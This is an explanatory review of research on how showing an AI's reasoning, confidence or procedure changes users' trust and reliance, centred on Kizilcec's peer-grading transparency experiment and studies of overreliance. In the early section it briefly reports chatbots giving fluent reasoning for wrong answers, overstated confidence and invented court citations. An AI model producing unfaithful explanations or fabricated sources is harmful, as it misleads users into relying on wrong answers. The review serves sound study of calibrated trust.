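# How showing reasoning, uncertainty or procedure changes trust in AI answers

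## What is disclosed, and how trust is measured

An AI system that answers questions can also display the reasoning behind an answer, state how sure it is, or describe how it arrived at the result, for instance by listing the websites it searched. Designers have long offered such disclosures to make people trust a system more, or trust it more sensibly. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this works, partly because the disclosures give users different kinds of information, and partly because researchers have used "trust" to mean a questionnaire score, a habit of following the system's answers, and the ability to tell when the system is wrong.

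### One answer shown four ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the last day to apply for a housing grant.

| Version | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Applications close on Friday 12 March." |
| With reasoning | "The scheme opened on 12 February and the rules allow four weeks, so applications close on Friday 12 March." |
| With a confidence statement | "Applications close on Friday 12 March. I am about 80% sure of this." |
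| With an account of how it was produced | "Applications close on Friday 12 March. I searched the housing agency's website, opened this year's notice and copied the date." |

A user can test the reasoning. For example, if the rules allow three weeks rather than four, the date is wrong. The user can't test the 80% figure this way, but if it is accurate, one in five such answers will be wrong, which helps the user decide whether to call the agency. The account of the search points to a document outside the chatbot, and how much that helps depends on whether the user can get the document. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses a similar deadline example to distinguish merely mentioning an official notice from providing a link that opens it.

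Any of these additions can be false. A chatbot can produce tidy reasoning for a wrong date, state 80% confidence in answers that are right half the time, or cite a notice that nobody published. Biswas and Lin describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had made up.

Displayed reasoning may be a reasoning trace or a post-hoc explanation. A reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its answer, which a product may show in full or as a summary. A post-hoc explanation is a justification the model writes after its answer. The line about the four-week window could be either, and a reader cannot tell which. The reader also cannot tell whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. An uncertainty display may be a percentage, a word such as "probably", a coloured label, or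 highlighting on the doubtful words.

Procedural information describes how a system produced a result, while outcome information is the data behind a particular result. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) told some students in an online course how an algorithm had adjusted the grades their classmates gave them, and showed others both this explanation and the raw grades.

### From expert systems to chatbots

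The idea that a program should explain itself goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied hand-written rules to specialist problems. The standard example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. According to Kizilcec, its explanations were meant to help users understand its reasoning and to give them confidence. These aims conflict when the reasoning is bad. Online shops and recommendation services later tried explanations too, with mixed results. In one experiment that Kizilcec reviews, telling people why a system had recommended something made them more likely to accept the recommendation but did not increase their trust in the system.

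Explainable AI developed around systems that did one narrow task well but in ways their users could not follow. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes the field's goal as winning trust for a machine that did not speak the user's language. Chatbots do speak it, and they supply a fluent explanation for nearly anything, right or wrong. Designers therefore have less reason to worry about baffling users than they once did, and more reason to worry that users will be convinced by explanations of wrong answers.

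### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Most of this research takes its vocabulary from John Lee and Katrina See, whose review *Trust in automation* (2004) dealt with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the autopilot on or writing a date from a chatbot's answer in a diary.

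Lee and See treated trust as an attitude in the middle of a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour, though many things can prevent this last step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or may judge that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

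People also rely on sources they do not much trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who thought their teaching assistants had more expertise than AI and complained about the AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics. But they often avoided asking the teaching assistants for fear of looking foolish. If people use the chatbot because it is convenient and anonymous, an explanation that changes their opinion of its competence may do little to change how they use it.

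More trust is an improvement only where people trusted the system less than it deserved. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them. Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Less trust is not always better either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk messages for people seeking health information, notes that lowering trust may drive users away from a tool altogether without improving their judgement of when to use it.

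Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. Lee and See put the phrase "appropriate reliance" in their subtitle but never defined it, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a later definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

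This definition focuses on single answers rather than the system as a whole. A user who knows that a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and trusts every answer to exactly that degree, has the right amount of trust but can't tell which answers to reject. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See called resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

### The measures

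The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Kizilcec averaged students' answers to four questions into an index from 0 to 6. The questions covered how well students understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how far they trusted their classmates to grade them fairly. Other questionnaires measure trust in a more everyday sense. In one that appears in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people rate statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "I can trust the system" from 1 to 7. Both kinds of questionnaire measure an overall impression, so they can't show whether the user noticed a wrong answer.

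Trust ratings may also reflect whether people agree with an answer, not just the quality of what the system disclosed. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Their reported trust tracked their agreement with the model's verdict far more closely than the soundness of its reasoning, and higher trust was associated with missing more errors.

Behavioural measures need an experimenter who knows which answers are wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, picked ten puzzles for one of their studies so that the AI got six right and four wrong. With a set like that, a researcher can count:

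- agreement, the share of all decisions in which the user ends up with the AI's answer;
- acceptance of right answers, the same share among the AI's correct answers only;
- acceptance of wrong answers, which is overreliance;
- error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that the user rejects and replaces with the right one.

Agreement with an AI's answer does not always show reliance, because the user might have given the same answer anyway. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis therefore included a design in which people answer first, then see the AI's answer, then decide whether to change their own. This design allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

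Measures of trust with similar names can count different things. Raees and Papangelis list one formula for over-reliance that counts only users who gave up a correct answer because of the AI, as a share of all initial disagreements. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of the answers a user *accepted* that were wrong. A result of 40% would therefore mean different things under these two measures.

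Other researchers measure only overall performance, testing whether a person with the AI decides better than a person alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. Employers and hospitals often want to know this, but an overall score can hide differences in how often people accept right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues had people judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning trace and people who saw arguments for and against the answer were equally accurate overall, at 60.4%. Those who saw the reasoning trace accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, while those who saw arguments for and against accepted about 68% and 47%. With about 25 people in each group, these differences are suggestive at best. Still, someone choosing a display for a pharmacy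 might reasonably prefer the arguments for and against, because people who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers.

### Ten answers, two users

An invented example shows how much the measures can disagree. An AI answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets six right. User A accepts all ten answers. User B accepts five of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, and rejects the other four. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one. Suppose A's interface gave smooth explanations and A rated their trust in it 6 out of 7, while B's interface flagged its doubtful answers and B gave it a 4.

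| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Agreement with the AI | 10 of 10 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Right answers accepted | 6 of 6 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Error recovery | 0 of 4 (0%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| User's final accuracy | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

A researcher who measured only the trust rating, only agreement, or only the acceptance of right answers would recommend A's interface, even though B gets two more questions right.

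B's advantage depends partly on the yes-or-no format. If each question had four options, B could reject three wrong answers but pick another wrong option each time, and so score 50%, lower than A. This is why Cohen and colleagues count an error as recovered only when the user supplies the correct solution.

The other is the AI's accuracy, *p*. If B still accepts five-sixths of right answers and rejects three-quarters of wrong ones, B scores (5/6)*p* + (3/4)(1 − *p*), while A scores *p*. Their scores are equal when *p* = 9/11, or about 82%. Above that point, B loses more by rejecting right answers than B gains by catching wrong ones. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, A scores 90% and B about 83%. Experimenters usually set the AI's accuracy well below 82%, at 60% in the ten-puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues and at 50% in the study by Palod and colleagues, because a nearly perfect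 AI would give people too few errors to catch. Their results are therefore much better evidence of whether a display helps people find errors than of whether it would raise the overall score of someone using a very accurate system.

Actual experiments have found the same kind of split. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37% to about 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

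People can report less trust in an AI without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. Participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but their reliance did not change significantly, though a study of 26 people could easily miss a modest change. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a wider gap between stated trust and behaviour. Students had four conversations with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer, and they learned the correct answer after each one. In a survey at the end, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they had just followed its advice on 61% of the final questions. Those were the questions they had been least sure about, so many may have distrusted the assistant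 but trusted their own guess even less.

The interface people like best can also mislead them most. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) varied the persona of a chatbot for health workers, rather than its reasoning or confidence. When the chatbot spoke as a friendly colleague, the workers followed 90% of its wrong advice. When it spoke as the health department, they followed 9.1% of the wrong advice and 90.5% of the right advice, but liked it less.

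## What theory predicts

Most predictions about disclosure come from research on subjects other than AI, such as legal disputes, people waiting to use a photocopier, and how the public reads unemployment figures. Some predict how people will feel about a system and others predict whether people can catch its mistakes, so two predictions about the same display can both be right.

### Fair procedures and bad results

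In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged simulated legal disputes and asked both winners and losers what they thought of the proceedings. People who had a real chance to present their side tended to judge the procedure fairer and be more satisfied with the verdict, even when they lost. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler extended this work in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people value fair treatment apart from any benefit it brings, because they take it as a sign of their standing in a group.

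If this carries over to algorithms, procedural information should help most when the result disappoints. A student with a poor grade has more reason than one with a good grade to wonder how the system calculated it, and may accept the grade on learning that the method corrects for harsh graders. Kizilcec also predicted that showing outcome information as well would undo this benefit by drawing attention back to the bad result, and tested both predictions on students' grades. The theory would be hard to defend if procedural information raised trust just as much among people who were pleased with their result, or if explaining a plainly unfair procedure worked as well as explaining a fair one.

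Procedural justice theory fits systems that make decisions about the user, such as grading, lending and content moderation. It fits a chatbot's answer about a grant deadline less well, because the user wants the right date and fair treatment is not at issue. The theory also explains why people accept decisions, including wrong ones. A student who accepts a wrong grade because the procedure was fair trusts the system more but is no better at telling when it errs.

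### Surprise and attention

Dual-process theories hold that people process information either quickly, by relying on habit and general impressions, or slowly and with effort, by examining the content. People need a reason to make the effort, and an expectation violation gives them one. Kizilcec therefore predicted that disclosure would have little effect on the trust of people who got the result they expected, because they would hardly read it. People who got a worse result than expected would read it closely, and their trust could rise or fall depending on what they found. An experiment that averaged over both groups might find no effect, which Kizilcec suggests is one reason earlier results were so mixed. Evidence that disclosure affects unsurprised users just as strongly would count against this account.

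Theory predicts that explanations are unlikely to expose the most dangerous wrong answers, which are those that look right. These answers give users no reason to read the explanation carefully, so the explanation itself would have to surprise them into doing so.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how features such as the applicant's final grade and English skills had pushed the score up or down. The charts for the inaccurate scores were also wrong. One showed an applicant's final grade sharply lowering their score, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade.

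Wrong scores surprised people more than accurate ones, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. But the charts did not make people more surprised by the wrong scores, and participants who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than participants who did not. The evidence about surprise is the weaker part of the study, because the researchers measured surprise with a single question, asked alongside the question about trust, and made it central only after preregistering a different model. The finding about the charts comes from an exploratory analysis, but it compares randomly assigned groups.

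### The cost of checking

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Someone may examine an explanation and still learn nothing about whether the answer is right. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a well-known class of problems in computer science whose solutions may take impractically long to find but are quick to check.

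A route through a maze helps the reader check the AI's answer however the AI found it, but most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed don't help with checking. For example, a system that labels a hotel review as fake may highlight the words that most influenced it, but the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the system responded to, largely irrelevant to this kind of decision, since even perfectly faithful highlighting can be useless for checking.

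Fok and Weld listed 29 published results and checked whether people working with the AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. People with the AI did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. They did not in 21 of the other 24 cases, and in the remaining three they also did better when given just the AI's answer and a confidence score. The split is remarkably clean, but Fok and Weld made the judgements about verification themselves, after the results had been published.

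In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the idea and preregistered most of their studies. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right answer. Checking is then worth 0.2 cents on average if a right answer pays one cent, and 10 cents if it pays 50. People should check when the gain seems worth the effort, and a good explanation reduces that effort.

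Across five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy when working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The table shows the main differences in overreliance.

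| Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mazes: answer only, compared with highlighted route | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium mazes: answer only, compared with highlighted route | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard mazes: answer only, compared with highlighted route | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Hard mazes: route in words, compared with highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
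| Hard mazes: bonus of 1 cent, compared with 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These figures are in the statistical model's units, not percentage points. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first, and an interval that includes zero means there may be no difference.

The highlighted route clearly helped only in the hard, 50-by-50 mazes. Easy mazes took so little effort to solve that the route saved people almost no work. A route written out as a list of directions was no better than no explanation, presumably because it was tedious to follow through the maze. In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

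Testing the theory requires measuring how hard an explanation is to check separately from the explanation's effects. Otherwise the theory's defenders could explain away any failure by saying the explanation was too hard to check. They might say this about the bar charts for job applicants, since comparing five bars with a CV may take as long as judging the applicant directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues took a first step by measuring how much pay people would give up for an explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. Broadly, the explanations people valued more were also the ones that reduced overreliance.

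The larger problem is that every wrong answer in these mazes came with a visible fault. The researchers did this deliberately, and they acknowledge that real AI explanations do not reliably reveal errors. Suppose a chatbot calculates a grant deadline by adding four weeks to an opening date of 12 February, when the scheme opened on 5 February. The deadline will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct, and a reader who checks only the reasoning will not find the error.

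### When any reason will do

A less flattering possibility is that people respond to the presence of an explanation and pay little attention to its content. The classic evidence comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. This is how many people agreed:

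| Request to use the machine | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Everyone who uses a photocopier has to make copies, so the second request contains no more information than the first. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of agreeing to a small favour when given any reason. When the favour was large, people seemed to consider the reason, and the empty one stopped working. The groups were small, however, so the gap between 60% and 93% is the difference between nine and 14 people out of 15.

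Later attempts to repeat the study had mixed results. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two experiments, with 42 and 96 people, that did not reproduce the result. It also reports that people cared what the reason was, agreeing less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick". *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action* (Benassi and colleagues, 1993) reproduced the pattern of agreement but found signs that people were thinking about the request. An empty reason may therefore sometimes get people to agree, but probably not because they have stopped thinking.

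Researchers call empty explanations "placebic", and the cue account predicts that they will raise trust about as much as real ones, for right and wrong answers alike. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested them in a mock nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Some users read, for example, that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nine of the ten people who saw placebic explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did all ten who saw real explanations and two of the ten who saw none. The app also recommended a salad for a woman who participants knew disliked salad. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

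This study is tiny, and its placebo is flawed. One of the supposedly empty explanations told users that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", which is a claim about quality. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. Participants found empty and informative explanations equally satisfying. In a later test without help, people who had seen informative explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones. Those who had seen empty explanations did no better than people who had seen none. The experiment supports the cue account for satisfaction but not for learning. The paper also reviews earlier work with conflicting results. In one experiment,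 empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier more often, but in another they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

Some explanations reduce trust, which seems to conflict with the idea that explanations persuade just by being present. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software agents that choose actions based on programmed beliefs and goals. People who received full explanations trusted a trustworthy system less than people who received none. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complicated. Explanations of why the agent did one thing rather than another produced more trust than the full ones. The maze studies also suggest that presence alone isn't enough, since people who saw the tedious written directions relied on wrong answers no more than people who saw no explanation.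 If explanations do work as cues, they probably do so only when they are short and seem clear.

The effect of explanations might also build up over time, which a twenty-minute experiment would miss. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people use trust as a substitute for explanation, and that a chatbot which wins trust with facile explanations now may lead people to ask for fewer later.

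### What stated doubt does to trust

A statement of uncertainty could lower trust in an adviser by suggesting incompetence, or raise it by suggesting honesty. People differ in which they infer. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, studies of environmental health risks found that between 25% and 49% of people took a range of estimates as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as the opposite.

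Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished doubt about the adviser from doubt about the event. In 11 studies, 4,806 people made forecasts with the help of advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice. A Chicago Booth summary, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, notes one exception: people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". On this evidence, a chatbot that gives a 70% probability should lose less trust than one that says it isn't sure, even if both are equally uncertain.

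Everyone knows that the future is uncertain, so people may accept uncertainty more readily in forecasts than in facts, which someone could in principle have looked up. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. Trust was 4.52 when the figure stood alone, 4.31 when a range followed it, and 3.51 when the text said that the true number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Only the verbal statement reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, and that drop was smaller, from 4.55 to 4.19. In the first four experiments combined, ranges slightly reduced trust in the figures but had almost no effect on trust in the source.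 *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people.

Both fears and hopes about stated doubt therefore look exaggerated, at least for human advisers and official statistics. It is also sensible to trust a number less when the range around it is wide, since the number is less informative. Designers should worry more about how little people noticed the amount of doubt. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was hardly changed. Chatbot users need to notice this difference to know which answers to check. That might be easier for a user who sees many answers side by side, some marked 95% and others 55%, than for a reader who sees one range in one article, but these experiments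 did not test that.

### Well-placed trust

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed the common complaint that the public has become too distrustful. She argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. To do this they need evidence they can assess, which more disclosure does not always supply. Openness can end secrecy without ending deception, and people who receive more information than they can check may be no better at judging whom to trust.

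Probability theory makes the point precise for AI answers. Suppose that an answer is 60% likely to be right, and that a convincing explanation appears for 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Of 100 such answers, 60 are right, and 48 of these come with a convincing explanation. Another 40 are wrong, and 28 of these come with one too. Someone who sees a convincing explanation should therefore believe the answer with probability

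48 / (48 + 28) ≈ 63%,

which is barely more than before. If convincing explanations appear for only 30% of wrong answers, there are 12 of them instead of 28, and the probability becomes

48 / (48 + 12) = 80%.

When a chatbot explains right answers equally well in two cases, a convincing explanation is stronger evidence in the case where wrong answers get one less often. If the chatbot can explain every answer convincingly, right or wrong, the explanation should not change the user's belief in the answer.

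An answer without a convincing explanation is less likely to be right than the average answer, with a 50% chance in the first case and 30% in the second. Average belief across all 100 answers stays at 60% in both cases, because the answers that lose credibility balance those that gain it. So if users already know how accurate a system is, explanations of individual answers should shift their trust from some answers to others without raising the average. If the average rises, users either underrated the system before or overrate it now.

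People who respond to explanations as mere cues take them as a sign that the answer is right, even when explanations of wrong answers are also convincing. Making explanations easier to check can help, because an explanation of a wrong answer stops being convincing when readers can see its flaw. The blue line in the maze had this effect, and explanations of right answers stayed as convincing as before.

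## The grading experiment

Kizilcec took the idea for his experiment from a dispute in a large university class on human-computer interaction. Each teaching assistant had graded all the homework for one group of students, and students with harsh graders noticed that classmates in other groups were getting better grades. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically to make them fair, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades. According to the marketing publisher WARC, this happened in 2014 and Kizilcec was a student in the class.

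The students had first received no explanation, then procedural information, then outcome information as well. Kizilcec used these three levels of explanation as the conditions of a randomised experiment in an online course.

### The course and the three texts

Large online courses have too many students for staff to grade every essay, so students often grade one another. An essay's final grade is usually the average or median of the grades several classmates give it. Kizilcec cites a course in which 66% of median peer grades came within 10% of the instructor's grade. Other researchers had improved accuracy by 30% with algorithms that corrected for each grader's bias and reliability. But it was unclear how to explain these corrections to students, most of whom still thought their grade was a simple average.

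Suppose three classmates give an essay 14, 15 and 10 points, and the third usually grades about three points lower than others. The algorithm might treat the 10 as a 13, which would raise the average from 13 to 14.

The experiment took place on Coursera, an online course website, among learners who had submitted an essay for peer grading. Kizilcec analyzed 103 of the 120 participants, excluding those who had not graded their own essay or had submitted it too late. After a learner and their classmates had graded the essay, the website showed the learner an adjusted grade with one of three texts, chosen at random.

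| Condition | Learners | What they read with their grade |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 39 | This is the grade you received from your peers. |
| Medium transparency | 34 | The grade is based on your peers' grades. A statistical procedure adjusted it for easy and harsh graders and for how accurately each person grades. |
| High transparency | 30 | The same explanation as in the medium condition, plus each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm adjusted it. |

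These are paraphrases. The original explanation called the method "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners can have understood. They could more easily understand that their grades had been corrected for harsh graders. Learners in the low condition also received an adjusted grade, but their text did not mention the adjustment.

On the same page, learners answered four questions about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in classmates, which together made up the trust index. The average score was 3.55 out of 6.

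Kizilcec counted learners' expectations as violated if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the adjusted peer grade. He could not study pleasant surprises because too few learners had underestimated their grade. A self-assigned grade is an imperfect measure of what someone expects, since a learner may think an essay deserves 15 points but expect classmates to give it 12.

### Trust among disappointed and other learners

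Average trust in each group was as follows. "Disappointed" learners are those whose expectations were violated.

| Condition | Disappointed learners | Other learners | Gap | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 | 0.003 |
| Medium transparency | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| High transparency | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 | 0.006 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading less overall (F(1,97) = 13.4, p < 0.001), and this gap varied between the three conditions (F(2,97) = 3.48, p = 0.035). This variation is the main support for Kizilcec's prediction that disclosure matters more to people who are unpleasantly surprised.

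Across all learners, transparency had no significant effect on trust (F(2,97) = 0.87, p = 0.42). The published figures imply average trust of about 3.6, 3.7 and 3.4 in the low, medium and high transparency conditions. These averages hide the pattern in the table because they combine the two groups.

The pattern also holds without the two-point cutoff. When Kizilcec used the exact difference between the two grades, larger disappointments went with lower trust in the low (r = −0.59) and high (r = −0.55) conditions, but not in the medium condition.

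Kizilcec compared disappointed learners with other learners within each condition. He did not report a direct test of whether disappointed learners trusted the grading more after reading the explanation than after reading the single sentence, which is what a course designer would want to know. He also did not report how many learners were disappointed, but his statistics imply about 20 in the low condition and 14 in the high condition. If about half the learners in the medium condition were disappointed too, a rough calculation gives these differences:

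| Comparison among disappointed learners | Difference in trust | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium compared with low | +0.70 | −0.1 to 1.5 |
| High compared with medium | −0.95 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| High compared with low | −0.25 | −1.2 to 0.7 |

So the evidence that the explanation raised disappointed learners' trust is weaker than it looks from the p-values for the gaps. The evidence that the raw grades lowered their trust again is a little stronger. It is unclear whether disappointed learners who saw everything trusted the grading any less than those who saw almost nothing.

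The gap also closed in the medium condition partly because learners whose expectations were met trusted the grading less there. Their average trust was 0.48 points lower than in the low condition, which accounts for about 40% of the change in the gap. Kizilcec concluded that transparency did not affect these learners, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. But the explanation could also have lowered their trust, since a learner who is happy with a grade and then reads that the algorithm had to correct for biased graders has a new reason to doubt the process.

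Kizilcec randomly assigned the three texts, and learners graded themselves before reading them, so disappointed learners can be compared fairly across the texts. It is harder to show that disappointment itself changed the texts' effect, because disappointment was not randomly assigned. People who overrate their essays may also be more confident, weaker writers, or more suspicious of their classmates, and any of these traits could change how they respond to an explanation.

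The result is also harder to interpret because the trust index didn't measure only trust in the algorithm. One of its four questions asked about trust in classmates. Another asked how well learners understood how their grade was computed, and an explanation could raise that rating without making anyone more trusting. This probably doesn't account for the whole result, because the understanding rating alone would have had to rise by 2.8 points on the 0-to-6 scale to move the index by 0.70.

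### More information or different information

Kizilcec concluded that designing for trust requires transparency that is "not too little and not too much". He described the findings as initial evidence for a bell-shaped relation, in which trust rises with transparency up to a point and then falls.

The experiment can't establish this, because the high condition added a different kind of information as well as more of it. Learners in the medium condition read about a procedure that applied to everyone, while those in the high condition also saw the raw grade each classmate had given their essay. Trust may have fallen because there was too much to read, or because of what those grades revealed.

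If the amount was the problem, a course should keep its explanation short, but if the raw grades were the problem, it could explain the algorithm at any length without showing those grades. Two more groups would have helped to separate these two possibilities, one that saw the raw grades with no explanation and one that read a much longer explanation with no raw grades.

Seeing raw grades can also give people good reasons to trust a system less. A learner who sees that three classmates gave the same essay 8, 12 and 17 points learns that the graders disagree widely. A learner whose average fell from 15 to 13 after the adjustment can complain about that specific change, which nobody in the medium condition could have done, while one whose average rose might be grateful. Kizilcec did not report separate results for learners whose grades went up and those whose grades went down.

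He also didn't compare the peer grades with an expert's, so we can't tell which disappointed learners were graded unfairly and which had overrated their work. The explanation may have reassured both groups equally. The experiment therefore tests whether disclosure raises trust, but not whether it helps people trust accurate grades more than inaccurate ones.

### Confusion or a reminder of the bad grade

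Kizilcec offered two explanations for the low trust in the high condition. The first was that the extra information confused people. Learners in the high condition did rate their understanding lower than those in the medium condition, even though they had read the same explanation and more. But Kizilcec noted that this rating could result from disappointment. People who don't want to accept that their essay was weak may prefer to think that they don't understand the grading.

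The second explanation, which matches his prediction, is that the raw grades drew students' attention back to the disappointing result. This is closer to what happened in the original class, where students had accepted the adjustment before they saw the numbers.

An experiment could test these explanations by presenting the raw grades more clearly, perhaps as a simple chart with a sentence about each adjustment. The chart should restore some trust if confusion was the problem, but it might lower trust further if the problem was attention to the bad result.

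Kizilcec also suspected that the explanation worked only because it described the adjustment as a way to make grades fairer. Describing a procedure without giving people a reason to think it fair might not have the same effect. He suggested that systems could offer procedural information to users who seem confused by a result, and let everyone else choose to find out more.

He listed the small sample, the reliance on questionnaires and the lack of interviews as limitations, and called for replications in other settings and for studies of what people do over time. The ratings don't show whether a disappointed learner who gives the grading a 3.72 instead of a 3.02 is less likely to appeal the grade or drop the course.

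### Later tests of the same idea

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with the same three texts. The closest extension is a study by Springer and Whittaker (2018), *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, in which 41 people wrote about an emotional experience while a meter rated how positive or negative the writing was. Some users also saw each word coloured according to its effect on the rating. Afterwards, users rated the meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. Springer and Whittaker measured expectation violation as the distance between the meter's rating and the user's own rating of the writing, also on a seven-point scale.

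Their statistical model predicts these accuracy ratings:

| Distance between the meter and the user's view | Meter only | Meter and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

In Springer and Whittaker's study, as in the grading experiment, disclosure helped most when the result was a bad surprise. But this time it clearly lowered ratings from users who got the result they expected. That makes the lower trust among satisfied learners in Kizilcec's medium condition harder to dismiss as chance, although the study measured perceived accuracy rather than trust.

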